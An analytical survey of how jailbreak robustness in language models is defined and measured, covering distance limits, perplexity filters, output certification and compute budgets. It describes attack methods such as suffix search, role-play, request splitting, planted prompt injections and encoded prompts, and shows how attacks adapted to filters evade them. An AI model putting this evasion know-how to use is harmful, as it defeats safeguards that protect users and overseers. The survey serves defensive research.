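|---|---|---|
| Harmful request plus a suffix | Yes, the request alone | No, though a limit keeps the request in place |
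| Full rewording | Yes, if the evaluator knows the original | Not in edits; in meaning, danger *falls* with distance |
| Role-play | Only if the request survives inside the story | No |
| Long conversation | No single one | No |
| Request split into innocent parts | None for a part on its own | No |
| Instruction hidden in a document | Partly, from the user's task | No |

Suffix attacks are the jailbreaks best suited to a distance limit, but their reference input is unusual because it is the most openly harmful version of the prompt. An image attack starts from a picture that the model classifies correctly and moves towards an error. A limit on the suffix keeps the harmful request in place but doesn't measure how dangerous the prompt is.

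Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, show what happens when researchers use the plain request as a reference and don't limit distance. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Their Resilience Gap is

share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to attacked requests.

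The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests, which are at distance zero, to 18.65% under attack. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests, so moving away from the plain request can make an attack weaker. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may fail to understand the rewritten request or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

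When an attacker fully rewords a request, edit distance tracks danger no better than it tracks meaning in ordinary text. Distance in meaning tracks danger better, but in the opposite direction from images, where a larger ε gives the attacker more room to do damage. A prompt that drifts far from the meaning of a harmful request stops being a harmful request, so the attacker wants to stay close. A limit on distance in meaning would therefore describe what the attacker must preserve anyway. It would also need a reliable measure of meaning, which the work on synonyms suggests is hard to build.

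Role-play may keep the request word for word inside a story, or it may spread the request across the plot so that no single sentence contains it. Even in the first case, an innocent request for help with a novel could add just as many words. Maple and colleagues found that role-play and templates were among the most effective attacks they tested, but they did not measure how much text each attack added.

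A reference can still be useful for training here. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version, records the model's own answer to the clean one, and trains the model to give that answer to both. The wrapper can be any length, but someone has to supply the pairs, so the method defines a set of examples rather than a boundary around everything an attacker might write.

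In a long conversation, the harmful request may never appear as one message. An attacker can stay within a limit on the distance between consecutive messages by taking many small steps. If the distance is measured from the first message instead, a limit strict enough to stop a short attack would also stop an hour of homework help, which moves further. Maple and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations out of their benchmark.

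Splitting a request into innocent parts is a problem for both conditions in the first table. Each part may be a question that ordinary users ask, at distance zero from a harmless prompt, and the model may answer every part without producing anything prohibited. The attacker then puts the answers together elsewhere. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, split 253 harmful tasks in this way and tested each part alone on three safety filters to check that it looked harmless. According to Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues in *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania presented evidence at a November 2025 seminar that a dedicated attacker can make such queries indistinguishable from benign ones.

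Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring what the attacker learns. Suppose a dangerous question has one correct answer, to which the attacker gives probability p₀ before questioning the model and p₁ afterwards. The leaked information is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The factor p₁ in front makes the measure depend on the attacker's final confidence in the right answer. Going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but the first counts as a hundred times as much leakage, because the second attacker still hardly believes the right answer. In the paper's experiments, split questions leaked more on average than a standard jailbreak method and set off fewer filters. The paper also proves that any mechanism that limits the leak must make the model less useful, since honest users need some of the same information.

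### Hidden instructions and the user's task

Prompt injection comes closest to having a proper reference. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a report, and someone has planted an instruction in the report to send an email. The user's task determines what the assistant should do, and the report without the planted text shows what it should have read. One can write a condition much like the one for images:

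for every change the attacker may make to the document, keep doing the user's task.

This gives a reference for the assistant's behaviour but no useful limit on the change, because one planted sentence can redirect the assistant while a complete rewrite of the report may be harmless. If the attacker wrote the whole web page, there is no clean version to restore, and only the user's task remains as a reference.

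Rando and colleagues count prompt injection as unbounded too, since almost any text the attacker controls can carry the attack. They acknowledge that success is often much clearer than for jailbreaks, because an evaluator can check, for example, whether the assistant sent a particular email. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web agents that distinguishes between diverting the agent from the user's task and fully achieving the attacker's goal. Only the first outcome has to be judged against the user's task.

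For prompt injection, specifying where the attacker may write is therefore more useful than specifying how much. The certificate of Cheng and colleagues already specifies both.

### What researchers lose without a limit

Adversarial training and proofs both need a defined set of inputs, either to search or to cover. Without one, Rando and colleagues say, defenders fall back on training against known attacks, training on changes to the model's internal numbers, adding separate filters, or altering prompts at random. They claim that none of these gives formally analysable security. This goes slightly too far, because erase-and-check is a filter with a precise guarantee against suffixes, although that guarantee exists only because Kumar and colleagues chose a limit.

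Results also become hard to compare. Two image defences tested at 8/255 face the same set of permitted changes, but jailbreak papers differ in their harmful requests, attacks, models, judges and scoring rules. Maple and colleagues conclude that these differences make success rates difficult to compare across benchmarks. A shared reference prompt fixes only part of the problem. The automatic judges in Maple and colleagues' study tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and a different judge would have given different rates.

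It also becomes unclear which attacks count. Rando and colleagues point out that a model reveals no real weakness when it repeats a harmful text that the user has just pasted in, yet this is presumably a jailbreak by the definition in *AISA*. Glukhov and colleagues' measure correctly gives this case a leak of zero, because the attacker learns nothing and so p₁ equals p₀. The measure wouldn't help with abuse or hate speech, where the harm isn't in what the attacker learns.

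Researchers now also study attackers who retrain a language model or delete parts of it, not just those who change its prompt, because an attacker who wants harmful information doesn't care whether the rest of the model still works. Nobody would allow retraining in a test that counts an image classifier's errors, because it makes causing errors trivial.

### Why a proof at small distance says little about free text

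In the image setting, the attacker is given a picture, and a certificate for that picture covers every change the attacker may make to it. A jailbreaker also chooses the starting point, and Gilmer and colleagues distinguished attackers by whether they can do this. If a defence provably refuses everything within 20 token changes of each of a thousand test requests, the attacker can look for a wording outside all of those ranges and needs only one. A certified rate of 92% on test requests therefore doesn't mean the defence has a 92% chance of withstanding such an attacker.

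In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that a small change to a request can take an attack outside a certified set. They tested erase-and-check, a filter whose proof assumes that the attacker leaves the harmful request intact. They slightly reworded one request so that the filter recognised neither the request nor the added attack string as harmful, and the model still began a harmful answer. This was a single example, not a measured success rate, and it doesn't contradict the proof.

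They conclude that the narrower a defence's threat model, the more likely the defence is to break when someone relaxes the limits on the attacker. They recommend stating the token budget together with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which parts of the input the attacker controls, whether images or sound are allowed, what output counts as success, and whether the attacker works on text or embeddings. Readers should ask for these details when a robustness claim gives only a token count.

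### Limiting the output instead of the input

Giving up the distance limit doesn't rule out proofs altogether. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a statement about every possible prompt. They have in mind an assistant with a narrow subject, such as a health chatbot, and a set F of unwanted answers outside that subject. Their condition is

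for every prompt x and every answer y in F, the probability of answering y is at most ε.

Here ε limits the probability of an output, not the size of a change to the input.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model L writes an answer y to the prompt. A small guide model G, trained only on the permitted subject, then computes how probable y is without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, the system releases it only when

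L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a threshold. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. The probability of releasing y on any one attempt can't exceed the right-hand side, so over all attempts

probability of answering y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The bound does not depend on the prompt x, so no wording can raise it. Suppose k is 5, the system makes one attempt, and a medical guide model gives a 50-token answer about tax fraud an average probability of 2^−10 per token. The bound is then 2^(250 − 500) = 2^−250. For a medical answer of the same length that gets 2^−3 per token, the bound is 2^100, which is above 1 and therefore does not restrict the answer.

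Emde and colleagues tested this on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with ε at 10^−5 and to 47.7% with ε at 10^−10, because the system rejected more correct answers.

The bound applies to each unwanted answer separately. There are so many ways to phrase an answer about tax fraud that their probabilities could add up to much more than ε. Nobody can list every unwanted answer, so the researchers check ε on a finite sample. The guide model also captures little of a sentence's meaning and may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so VALID keeps a chatbot on its subject without making its answers on that subject safe. A general assistant is supposed to discuss chemistry and computer security, so a guide trained on all its permitted subjects would exclude very little.

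Other recent certificates replace distance with probability. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes upper limits on the risk of unsafe output that hold with high probability under stated assumptions. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe answer when the jailbreak is drawn at random from a specified collection. For ten prompts with 50 random jailbreaks each, the lower bound on that probability averaged 39% for a small Llama model and 52% for a small Qwen model. On three of the prompts it was zero for both models. Specifying a collection gives a well-defined set of attacks without needing a distance, but a real attacker will keep using whichever jailbreak works instead of drawing at random.

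### Objections to the argument

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that the limit on images was also artificial, so researchers who study unlimited jailbreaks have moved from a toy problem to the real one. They largely accept this account of the image research, but argue that a paper should state whether it studies real-world security or tries to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration that a deployed model gives dangerous answers is valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely, but they think scientific work needs formal problems on which researchers can measure progress.

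This division seems sensible. The objection does weaken the claim that jailbreaks have "no meaningful bound", since Brown and colleagues' contest shows that image researchers did not have to adopt one either. But jailbreaks do lack a limit that follows from the definition of the attack. With a picture of a cat, closeness to the original was at least a rough stand-in for still showing a cat.

If the image limit was a choice, researchers could set a similar limit for text by allowing only prefixes of a fixed length or a bounded amount of rewording. Rando and colleagues mention both options and say the field has largely avoided them. They call for well-defined sub-problems, and add that if researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope for the broader ones.

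The work on suffixes supports using a distance limit. A 20-token limit was arbitrary, but it gave researchers something to train against and made a simple certificate possible. Fixed-length additions are probably better suited to a limit than rewording is, because anyone can count tokens once the tokenizer is fixed, whereas a limit on rewording needs an agreed measure of meaning. The danger is that people will take a useful claim, such as "robust to 20-token suffixes on these requests", and report it as "robust to jailbreaks", which doesn't follow from it.

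A different objection is that a ban on certain outputs in every context should be easier to enforce than an image classifier's task, which is to answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that attackers can split a request into harmless questions. Some researchers hope to detect harmful output in advance from patterns in the model's internal numbers, but new attacks later defeated similar detectors for adversarial images.

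The objection is right for narrow systems, as VALID shows. A general assistant that refuses everything also never produces prohibited output, and Maple and colleagues observe that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". But the developer also wants useful answers to legitimate questions. Whether a refusal is correct depends on the prompt, so requiring usefulness brings back the dependence on input that the rule seemed to remove.

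Text might still be easier to defend than images. Nicholas Carlini, one of Rando's co-authors, said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that text offers far fewer dimensions to attack, which might help a lot. Carlini could tell within two days whether a new image defence worked, but didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model. If that is right, someone could build a language-model defence that works without being able to show that it does.

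Companies may not need to solve this problem. They can combine a trained model with input and output filters and accept a small remaining risk. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have clearly protected users. But they object that outsiders can't rigorously test complex and secret defences, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious security failures.

The objection is sound practical advice, and a company shouldn't postpone filters until someone finds the right distance. But the combined risk is hard to quantify because the layers' failures aren't independent when an attacker designs a prompt to pass all of them. If they were independent, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would let only 0.1% through. A request split into innocent parts may also give none of the layers anything to catch. A company that relies on layers therefore needs to test them against attackers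 who target the whole system.

Finally, some researchers see progress already because newer models are harder to jailbreak. Rando and colleagues think this may well be true of average attacks, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Maple and colleagues' results can't settle whether the worst case has improved, because their 18.65% is an average over eleven known techniques, and someone who wants one harmful answer needs only one technique that works.

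## Limiting how unnatural a prompt may be

Even when a jailbreak has no original to measure from, an evaluator can ask whether the prompt looks like something people write. This gives a limit that needs no reference input. If U(p) scores how unnatural a prompt is and γ is the highest score allowed, a model M is robust when

for every prompt p with U(p) ≤ γ, M(p) ∉ H,

where H is the set of prohibited outputs. The attacker may write anything that could pass for ordinary text. The usual score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model.

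### Perplexity by hand

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity takes the inverse of each probability and averages them geometrically over the n tokens of a text:

PPL(x) = ( 1/P(x₁) × 1/P(x₂ | x₁) × … × 1/P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) )^(1/n)

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as if 50 tokens were equally likely.

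A bigram model looks only at the previous token. It counts how often each pair of tokens occurs in a large collection of text and computes

P(w | v) = (count of "v w" + 1) / (count of v + size of the vocabulary).

The added 1 stops an unseen pair from having a probability of zero, which would make the perplexity infinite.

A collection might have a vocabulary of 100 words, in which "open" occurs 100 times, 39 of them before "the", and "the" occurs 900 times, 99 of them before "door". Then P(the | open) = (39 + 1)/(100 + 100) = 0.2 and P(door | the) = (99 + 1)/(900 + 100) = 0.1. The prompt "open the door" has two word pairs, so its perplexity is √(5 × 10), or about 7. If "door" also occurs 100 times and neither "open door" nor "door the" ever occurs, both probabilities in the scrambled prompt "open door the" are 1/200 and its perplexity is 200.

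### A trillion tokens of word pairs

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) set a limit on how unnatural a jailbreak prompt may be. They counted token pairs in one trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and program code. From these counts, they computed the bigram perplexity of each eight-token window in the prompt. A prompt is allowed only if every window scores below 38,276, so an attacker can't hide a strange suffix by surrounding it with ordinary prose.

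They chose the threshold so that 99.9% of windows from held-out text would pass. On a separate set of 27,630 ordinary instructions, 99.9% of whole prompts also passed. They also tried windows of 2, 4 and 16 tokens, and counting sequences longer than pairs. Longer sequences worked worse because most are rare even in ordinary text, so the threshold has to rise to let ordinary text through, which also lets in more gibberish.

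The perplexity limit is lenient. It is calculated with Llama 2's tokenizer, which has 32,000 tokens, and is higher than the perplexity of 32,000 that any text would have under a model that considered every token equally likely. The limit still excludes typical gibberish because a bigram model assigns most of its probability to common token pairs and very little to the rare pairs found in gibberish. Suffixes produced by random search without any limit had a median perplexity of about 12 million.

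Boreiko and colleagues use a table of word-pair counts, even though a neural language model predicts text far better, because they want one limit that applies to every model under test. A filter based on the target's own perplexity would change with the target. The table also contains no neural network for an attacker to exploit, and looking up a pair takes almost no compute.

It is also easy to inspect, because anyone can see which pairs made a prompt fail and what kind of text they come from. For example, successful GCG suffixes against Llama-2-7B used pairs typical of Reddit unusually often, and unlimited random search against the same model relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the collection.

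Their last reason concerns how hard the filter is to attack. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, random search succeeded 62% of the time under both the bigram limit and a limit on Llama 2's own perplexity, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation under the perplexity limit. They argue that a neural filter can therefore look stronger than it is because evaluators give up too early. That is a good reason to prefer counts in a benchmark, though a company defending a product benefits when attacks take more computation.

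### Attacks that know about the limit

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each attack was limited to one message, and every model had a system prompt telling it to be safe. They first applied the filter to finished attacks, then restricted each attack's search to texts that pass the filter.

| Attack | What it writes | No limit | Limit, attack not adapted | Limit, attack adapted |
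|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | A suffix inside a handwritten template | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GCG | A suffix | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Text before the request | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | A rewritten request | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | A suffix of tokens the target finds likely | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

(The paper prints 0.09 for unadapted GCG, but the ten rates behind that average come to 0.009.)

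The attacks recovered most of their success once they were adapted to the filter, so the fourth column alone would wrongly suggest that the filter had solved the problem of gibberish. The adapted random-search suffixes against Llama-2-7B had a median perplexity of 36,045, just under the limit. They used nearly the whole budget, as attacks on images tend to do with ε.

This reversed an earlier finding. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had added a perplexity penalty to GCG and found that the attack could not produce prompts that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. They suggested that filters might hold up better for text than they had for images, but cautioned that a better search could change this, as one later did.

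The size of the drop varied by model. Random search's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on Llama 3.1 8B. Even without the limit, its suffixes for the newer model used more common word pairs, so the limit restricted them less.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks. In a test on the first 50 requests, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate against Llama-2-7B when the threshold admitted only 95% of ordinary text. But a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would reject about 50,000 of them, compared with about 1,000 at the original threshold. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable in practice.

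In their human evaluation, two of the researchers labelled 2,000 model answers, rather than prompts, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was both harmful and relevant. The automatic judge used for the table matched their labels 92% of the time. It missed 18% of the real successes and wrongly counted 4% of the failures as successes. Success rates of 2% to 5%, such as PAIR's on most of the Llama models, are therefore hard to tell from zero.

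Nobody in that evaluation judged whether the *prompts* looked natural, and the adapted suffixes probably don't. Their median perplexity under Llama 2, measured over eight-token windows, was 56,338, far above the 5,000 threshold the researchers set for a windowed Llama 2 filter. The printed example is a jumble of mostly common English words. The limit is meant to admit only prompts that could plausibly be ordinary text, but it seems to let through some that are less natural than that.

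### What the comparison shows

The limit is most useful for comparing attacks. When the same limit applies to all of them, GCG and random search lose about as much effectiveness as the attacks designed to be fluent, and they remain more effective on average. Before the limit was introduced, a researcher with a fluent but weak attack could dismiss GCG as impractical because any filter would catch it.

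However, these results do not show that searching for tokens works better than persuasion. The random search keeps the handwritten template of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which can succeed without any suffix. Some of the 0.82 may therefore come from the template's fluent English, which the limit would not exclude. GCG, which has no template, scored 0.24.

PAIR's 0.13 is also a poor estimate of how well rewriting can work, because it depends on the model that does the rewriting, here Mixtral from 2023, and on the safe system prompt. PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna-13B in this study, while Fu and colleagues measured 84% on the smaller Vicuna-7B with their own set-up and scoring.

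### Fluent jailbreaks on newer models

A perplexity limit should miss role-play and persuasion, because they consist of ordinary sentences. Pratap and colleagues tested this on recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with the same public jailbreaks they used against erase-and-check. Their perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, and all 346 successful jailbreaks passed.

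The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each counted once for each model and threshold. Pratap and colleagues also define the jailbreaks they study partly by their ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter was bound to have trouble detecting them. Still, the jailbreaks scored at or below the range for harmless prompts, so a stricter threshold would reject most harmless prompts before it caught the jailbreaks.

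*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) shows the same split between kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Its test pooled prompts from several attacks and removed those with the highest perplexity. Removing the top 10% left 424 GCG prompts, and removing the top 20% left 213. The number of AutoDAN prompts fell from 1,040 to 1,038.

Attack text can be more natural than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents planted in the collections that a model searches for answers. Among financial texts, the genuine documents had a mean perplexity of 20.1 and the planted ones 11.4. A filter that rejected high-perplexity text there would mostly remove genuine documents.

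Perplexity filters can also miss text that looks like gibberish to people. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, such as writing them backwards or in binary. Perplexity under small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals. Binary, for example, may be meaningless to a reader, but it uses very few symbols, so the next one is easier to guess. The average number of characters per token, a much simpler measure, worked better. Tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so a prompt with an average below about 2.7 to 2.9, depending on the tokenizer, is probably encoded. This rule was more than 99% accurate on their English prompts, but it needed a second tokenizer to handle languages such as Chinese and Arabic.

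A less natural prompt also doesn't reliably make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much worse models did on five benchmarks when the questions were placed inside a jailbreak. Across six model configurations, the jailbreak's perplexity did not significantly predict the drop in performance.

### Who has to find the prompt natural

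Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot or uploads a doctored picture to one usually has no other person to deceive. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that making an attack invisible therefore has little value, and they preferred to limit the attacker's computation instead.

When an attacker plants text for somebody else's assistant to read, a person may also see the text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied instructions hidden in emails, which the recipient might open. They filtered emails by perplexity, computed on the email alone because the attacker controls only that part. The filter caught between 68% and 90% of attacks that produce gibberish, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless emails. It did poorly against attacks written in readable language.

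Even with a reader present, perplexity is a bad guide to what that reader would notice. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three sentences with their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

A typing error can preserve a sentence's meaning yet raise its perplexity far more than an edit that reverses the meaning. With jailbreaks, perplexity is just as poor a guide to whether a prompt looks suspicious. Most readers would be suspicious of a prompt that asks the model to play a character with no rules, but its perplexity is ordinary. A web address full of tracking codes has high perplexity, though it would worry nobody.

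If a service filters out unnatural prompts, an attacker's prompt must be natural enough to pass the filter, whether or not anyone reads it. Without such a filter, a limit on unnaturalness excludes attacks that would work.

### Typing errors, code and Finnish

Ordinary users have to get past the filter too, and some of them write text that a language model finds improbable.

An isolated typing error should pass the bigram limit. An eight-token window has seven pairs. If an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a hundred and an unseen pair one in a billion, a window with two unseen pairs has a perplexity of (100⁵ × 10¹⁸)^(1/7) = 10,000 and passes. A window with three has a perplexity of (100⁴ × 10²⁷)^(1/7) = 100,000 and fails. One strange token creates two unseen pairs, one on each side, so a window with a single error can pass, but two errors close together may make it fail. A misspelled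 word that the tokenizer breaks into several odd pieces could fail by itself. People who type badly or write in heavy slang will fail the limit more often.

Length also matters, because one failing window rejects the whole prompt. The ordinary instructions, of which 99.9% passed, averaged 30 tokens, or 23 windows each. A pasted document of 2,000 tokens has 1,993 windows, so it is probably more likely to be rejected.

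How a filter scores code depends largely on its model's training data. Partly for this reason, Boreiko and colleagues included program code in their trillion tokens. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics tend to have high perplexity, and that a single threshold may not suit every topic.

Other languages fared much worse than English when Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and ran the filter again:

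| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Korean | 0% |

They say the filter generalises well on average and consider these rates relatively low, given that it was built on an officially English collection. That seems generous, because a chat service that rejected two thirds of Finnish requests and more than a third of French ones would be unusable in Finland or France.

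They attribute the pattern mainly to grammar, since languages like Finnish build many forms of each word. This doesn't explain why Russian, which also has many word forms, does so well. The tokenizer may be part of the reason, because it splits much Chinese, Korean and Russian text into very short pieces, and pairs of short pieces repeat often. If so, the filter may also let through more gibberish in those scripts.

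### A limit that the defender can enforce

The best argument for a naturalness limit is that a running system can apply it, because perplexity depends only on the incoming prompt. A classifier can't check whether a picture is within 8/255 of the original, because it doesn't have the original. A chatbot can't check whether a suffix has more than 20 tokens, because nothing marks where the request ends. A perplexity limit can therefore describe a real filter, and one that uses a table of word pairs needs so little computation that it can run in front of any model without a graphics processor.

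Companies can already install such filters. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for part of its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a check that uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. It flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. The documentation reports that this catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks, with false alarms on 0.04% of other prompts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so 49 had to be caught, and the attacks had not been adapted to evade the filter.

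Even with a false-positive rate of 0.04%, most of the filter's alarms can be false. If one prompt in 10,000 carries a GCG suffix, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. The filter would catch about 98 of them and flag about 400 harmless prompts.

The other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. It targets long, predictable prompts, presumably because handwritten jailbreaks tend to be long and fluent. At the default threshold, it catches 31.19% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other prompts. NVIDIA warns that both checks produce significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English. The checks take roughly a tenth of a second per prompt on a graphics processor and two seconds or more without one.

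A false alarm does less damage if the system doesn't reject the prompt outright. At the threshold Jain and colleagues chose, their filters flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary English instructions on average. The researchers called losing about one in ten "untenable" and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences, such as having a second model paraphrase them. A user with an odd but harmless prompt then gets a slightly worse answer instead of none, which makes a stricter threshold easier to tolerate.

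Robustness results under a naturalness limit should state the scoring model, its tokenizer, the window, the threshold and how much legitimate traffic the limit rejects. A perplexity limit of 5,000 under Llama 2 and one of 38,276 under a bigram model each let through 99.9% of ordinary English, so readers can tell almost nothing about how strict a limit is from the threshold alone.

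## Limiting the attacker's queries and computation

An effort limit lets the attacker write any text but restricts the work that goes into finding it. Like a naturalness limit, which restricts the text itself, it needs no reference input. Security engineers have long judged systems by the effort needed to break them, which they call the work factor. A password, for example, is considered secure if guessing it would take too long, even though it could eventually be guessed.

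For an effort budget B and a tolerated success rate τ, the condition is

for every attacker who spends at most B, the share of harmful requests that succeed is at most τ.

A limit on queries and computation restricts the attacker without specifying which inputs are allowed, so it doesn't help with adversarial training or certificates. Cryptographers can sometimes make an argument that covers every possible attacker with a given amount of computation, but nobody has such an argument for a language model. Evaluators therefore run particular attacks and record the queries and computation each one uses. The successful attack that uses the least gives an upper bound on the work factor, because a better attack might use less.

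### Choosing a unit

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Answers requested from the target model | Searching on other models, and the work of writing each prompt |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic done by every model involved | Human effort, and the risk of being noticed and banned |
| Money | Whatever the attacker has to buy | Tools and skills the attacker already has |
| Expert time | Hours of human work | Differences in skill between people |

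*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting queries rather than FLOPs. Every attack on a hosted model has to query it, anyone can count the queries, and providers limit them through quotas and account suspensions. The FLOPs a closed model uses are generally unknown, and two attacks with equal FLOPs may send the target very different numbers of suspicious prompts.

In a comparison of 11 attacks given the same number of queries, the ranking depended on that number. With five queries per request to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and an attack that makes random changes to the request succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 queries, the random attack succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Researchers could therefore make either attack look stronger by their choice of query limit.

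A query count can also understate the computation an attack uses. ReNeLLM, another rewriting attack, succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests across five models, with only 3.9 queries per request. But it may call its own language model many times before it queries the target. For this reason, He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's model separately.

### An attack's cost in FLOPs

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, add up the computation instead. For a model with N parameters processing L tokens, they estimate the cost of one forward pass as

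C ≈ 2 × N × L.

Generating a 250-token answer with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs). Computing gradients adds about twice that amount.

The comparison covered three attacks, each limited to ten steps per request. The template attack disguises the request with one of eight fixed templates, so each step requires generating one answer. PAIR also has to run the model that rewrites the prompt. GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, computes gradients and tries 128 candidate suffixes in every step.

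For each number of steps, they plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. They summarise the curve by the computation at which the attack has broken half the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, on the 200 requests they took from HarmBench, the results were:

| Attack | Broken within ten steps | TFLOPs to break half |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
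| Templates | 94% | 22.8 |

All three attacks had ten steps, so counting steps hides the differences in how much computation they used. GCG needed 17.5 times as many FLOPs as templates to break half the requests, and it broke fewer in the end. However, ten steps is a very short run for GCG, enough to test at most 1,280 suffixes, or 0.5% of the number that Zou and colleagues allowed. The finding by Ehghaghi and colleagues that GCG never reached 50% applies only to this short search.

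### Whether the bill includes the judge

After every step, Llama-3.1-8B judges whether the answer is harmful. The compute formula for each attack includes this judge, but the published totals don't match the stated token counts. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the judge's input at roughly 2,000 tokens, so one judgement should take about 2 × 8 billion × 2,000, or 32 TFLOPs, which is more than the 22.8 TFLOPs listed as the total for templates.

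The totals probably do include a judge, but one that reads much less text. On the smallest target, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an answer takes at most about 0.3 TFLOPs, so ten answers would take only about 3, but the listed total is 8.2. A judge that uses between 5 and 8 TFLOPs per answer would explain the difference. According to an appendix, the software truncates the request and the answer before judging them, which also suggests that the judge reads less text.

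If this is right, judging accounts for more than half the computation in each template attempt on the 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker who reads the answers directly doesn't need that computation. Removing the judge would widen the gap between templates and GCG, so the main comparison still holds.

The comparison of model sizes is less reliable. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7B one, the computation needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient search and poorly against templates. But a fixed amount of computation for judging would hide much of the rise for templates. The larger model also has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of GCG's 20-fold rise comes from the extra computation in each step, not from extra steps. The success rates are better evidence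 for their conclusion, since GCG's fell from 99% to 73% and the template attack's only from 99% to 94%.

GCG's totals have a similar problem. At the stated lengths, one step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take about 210 TFLOPs, yet the table lists a total of only 59.3 TFLOPs for breaking half the requests to one such model. Logged token counts are a better basis for a FLOP budget than these totals.

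### Training stage, type of harm and borrowed models

Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The middle three columns show the TFLOPs needed for an attack to succeed on half the requests.

| Stage of training | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Broken by templates in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
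| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

The model was hardest to break after the first stage of further training, and the later stages made it easier to break. A developer who tests only an intermediate version could therefore overestimate the robustness of the released version.

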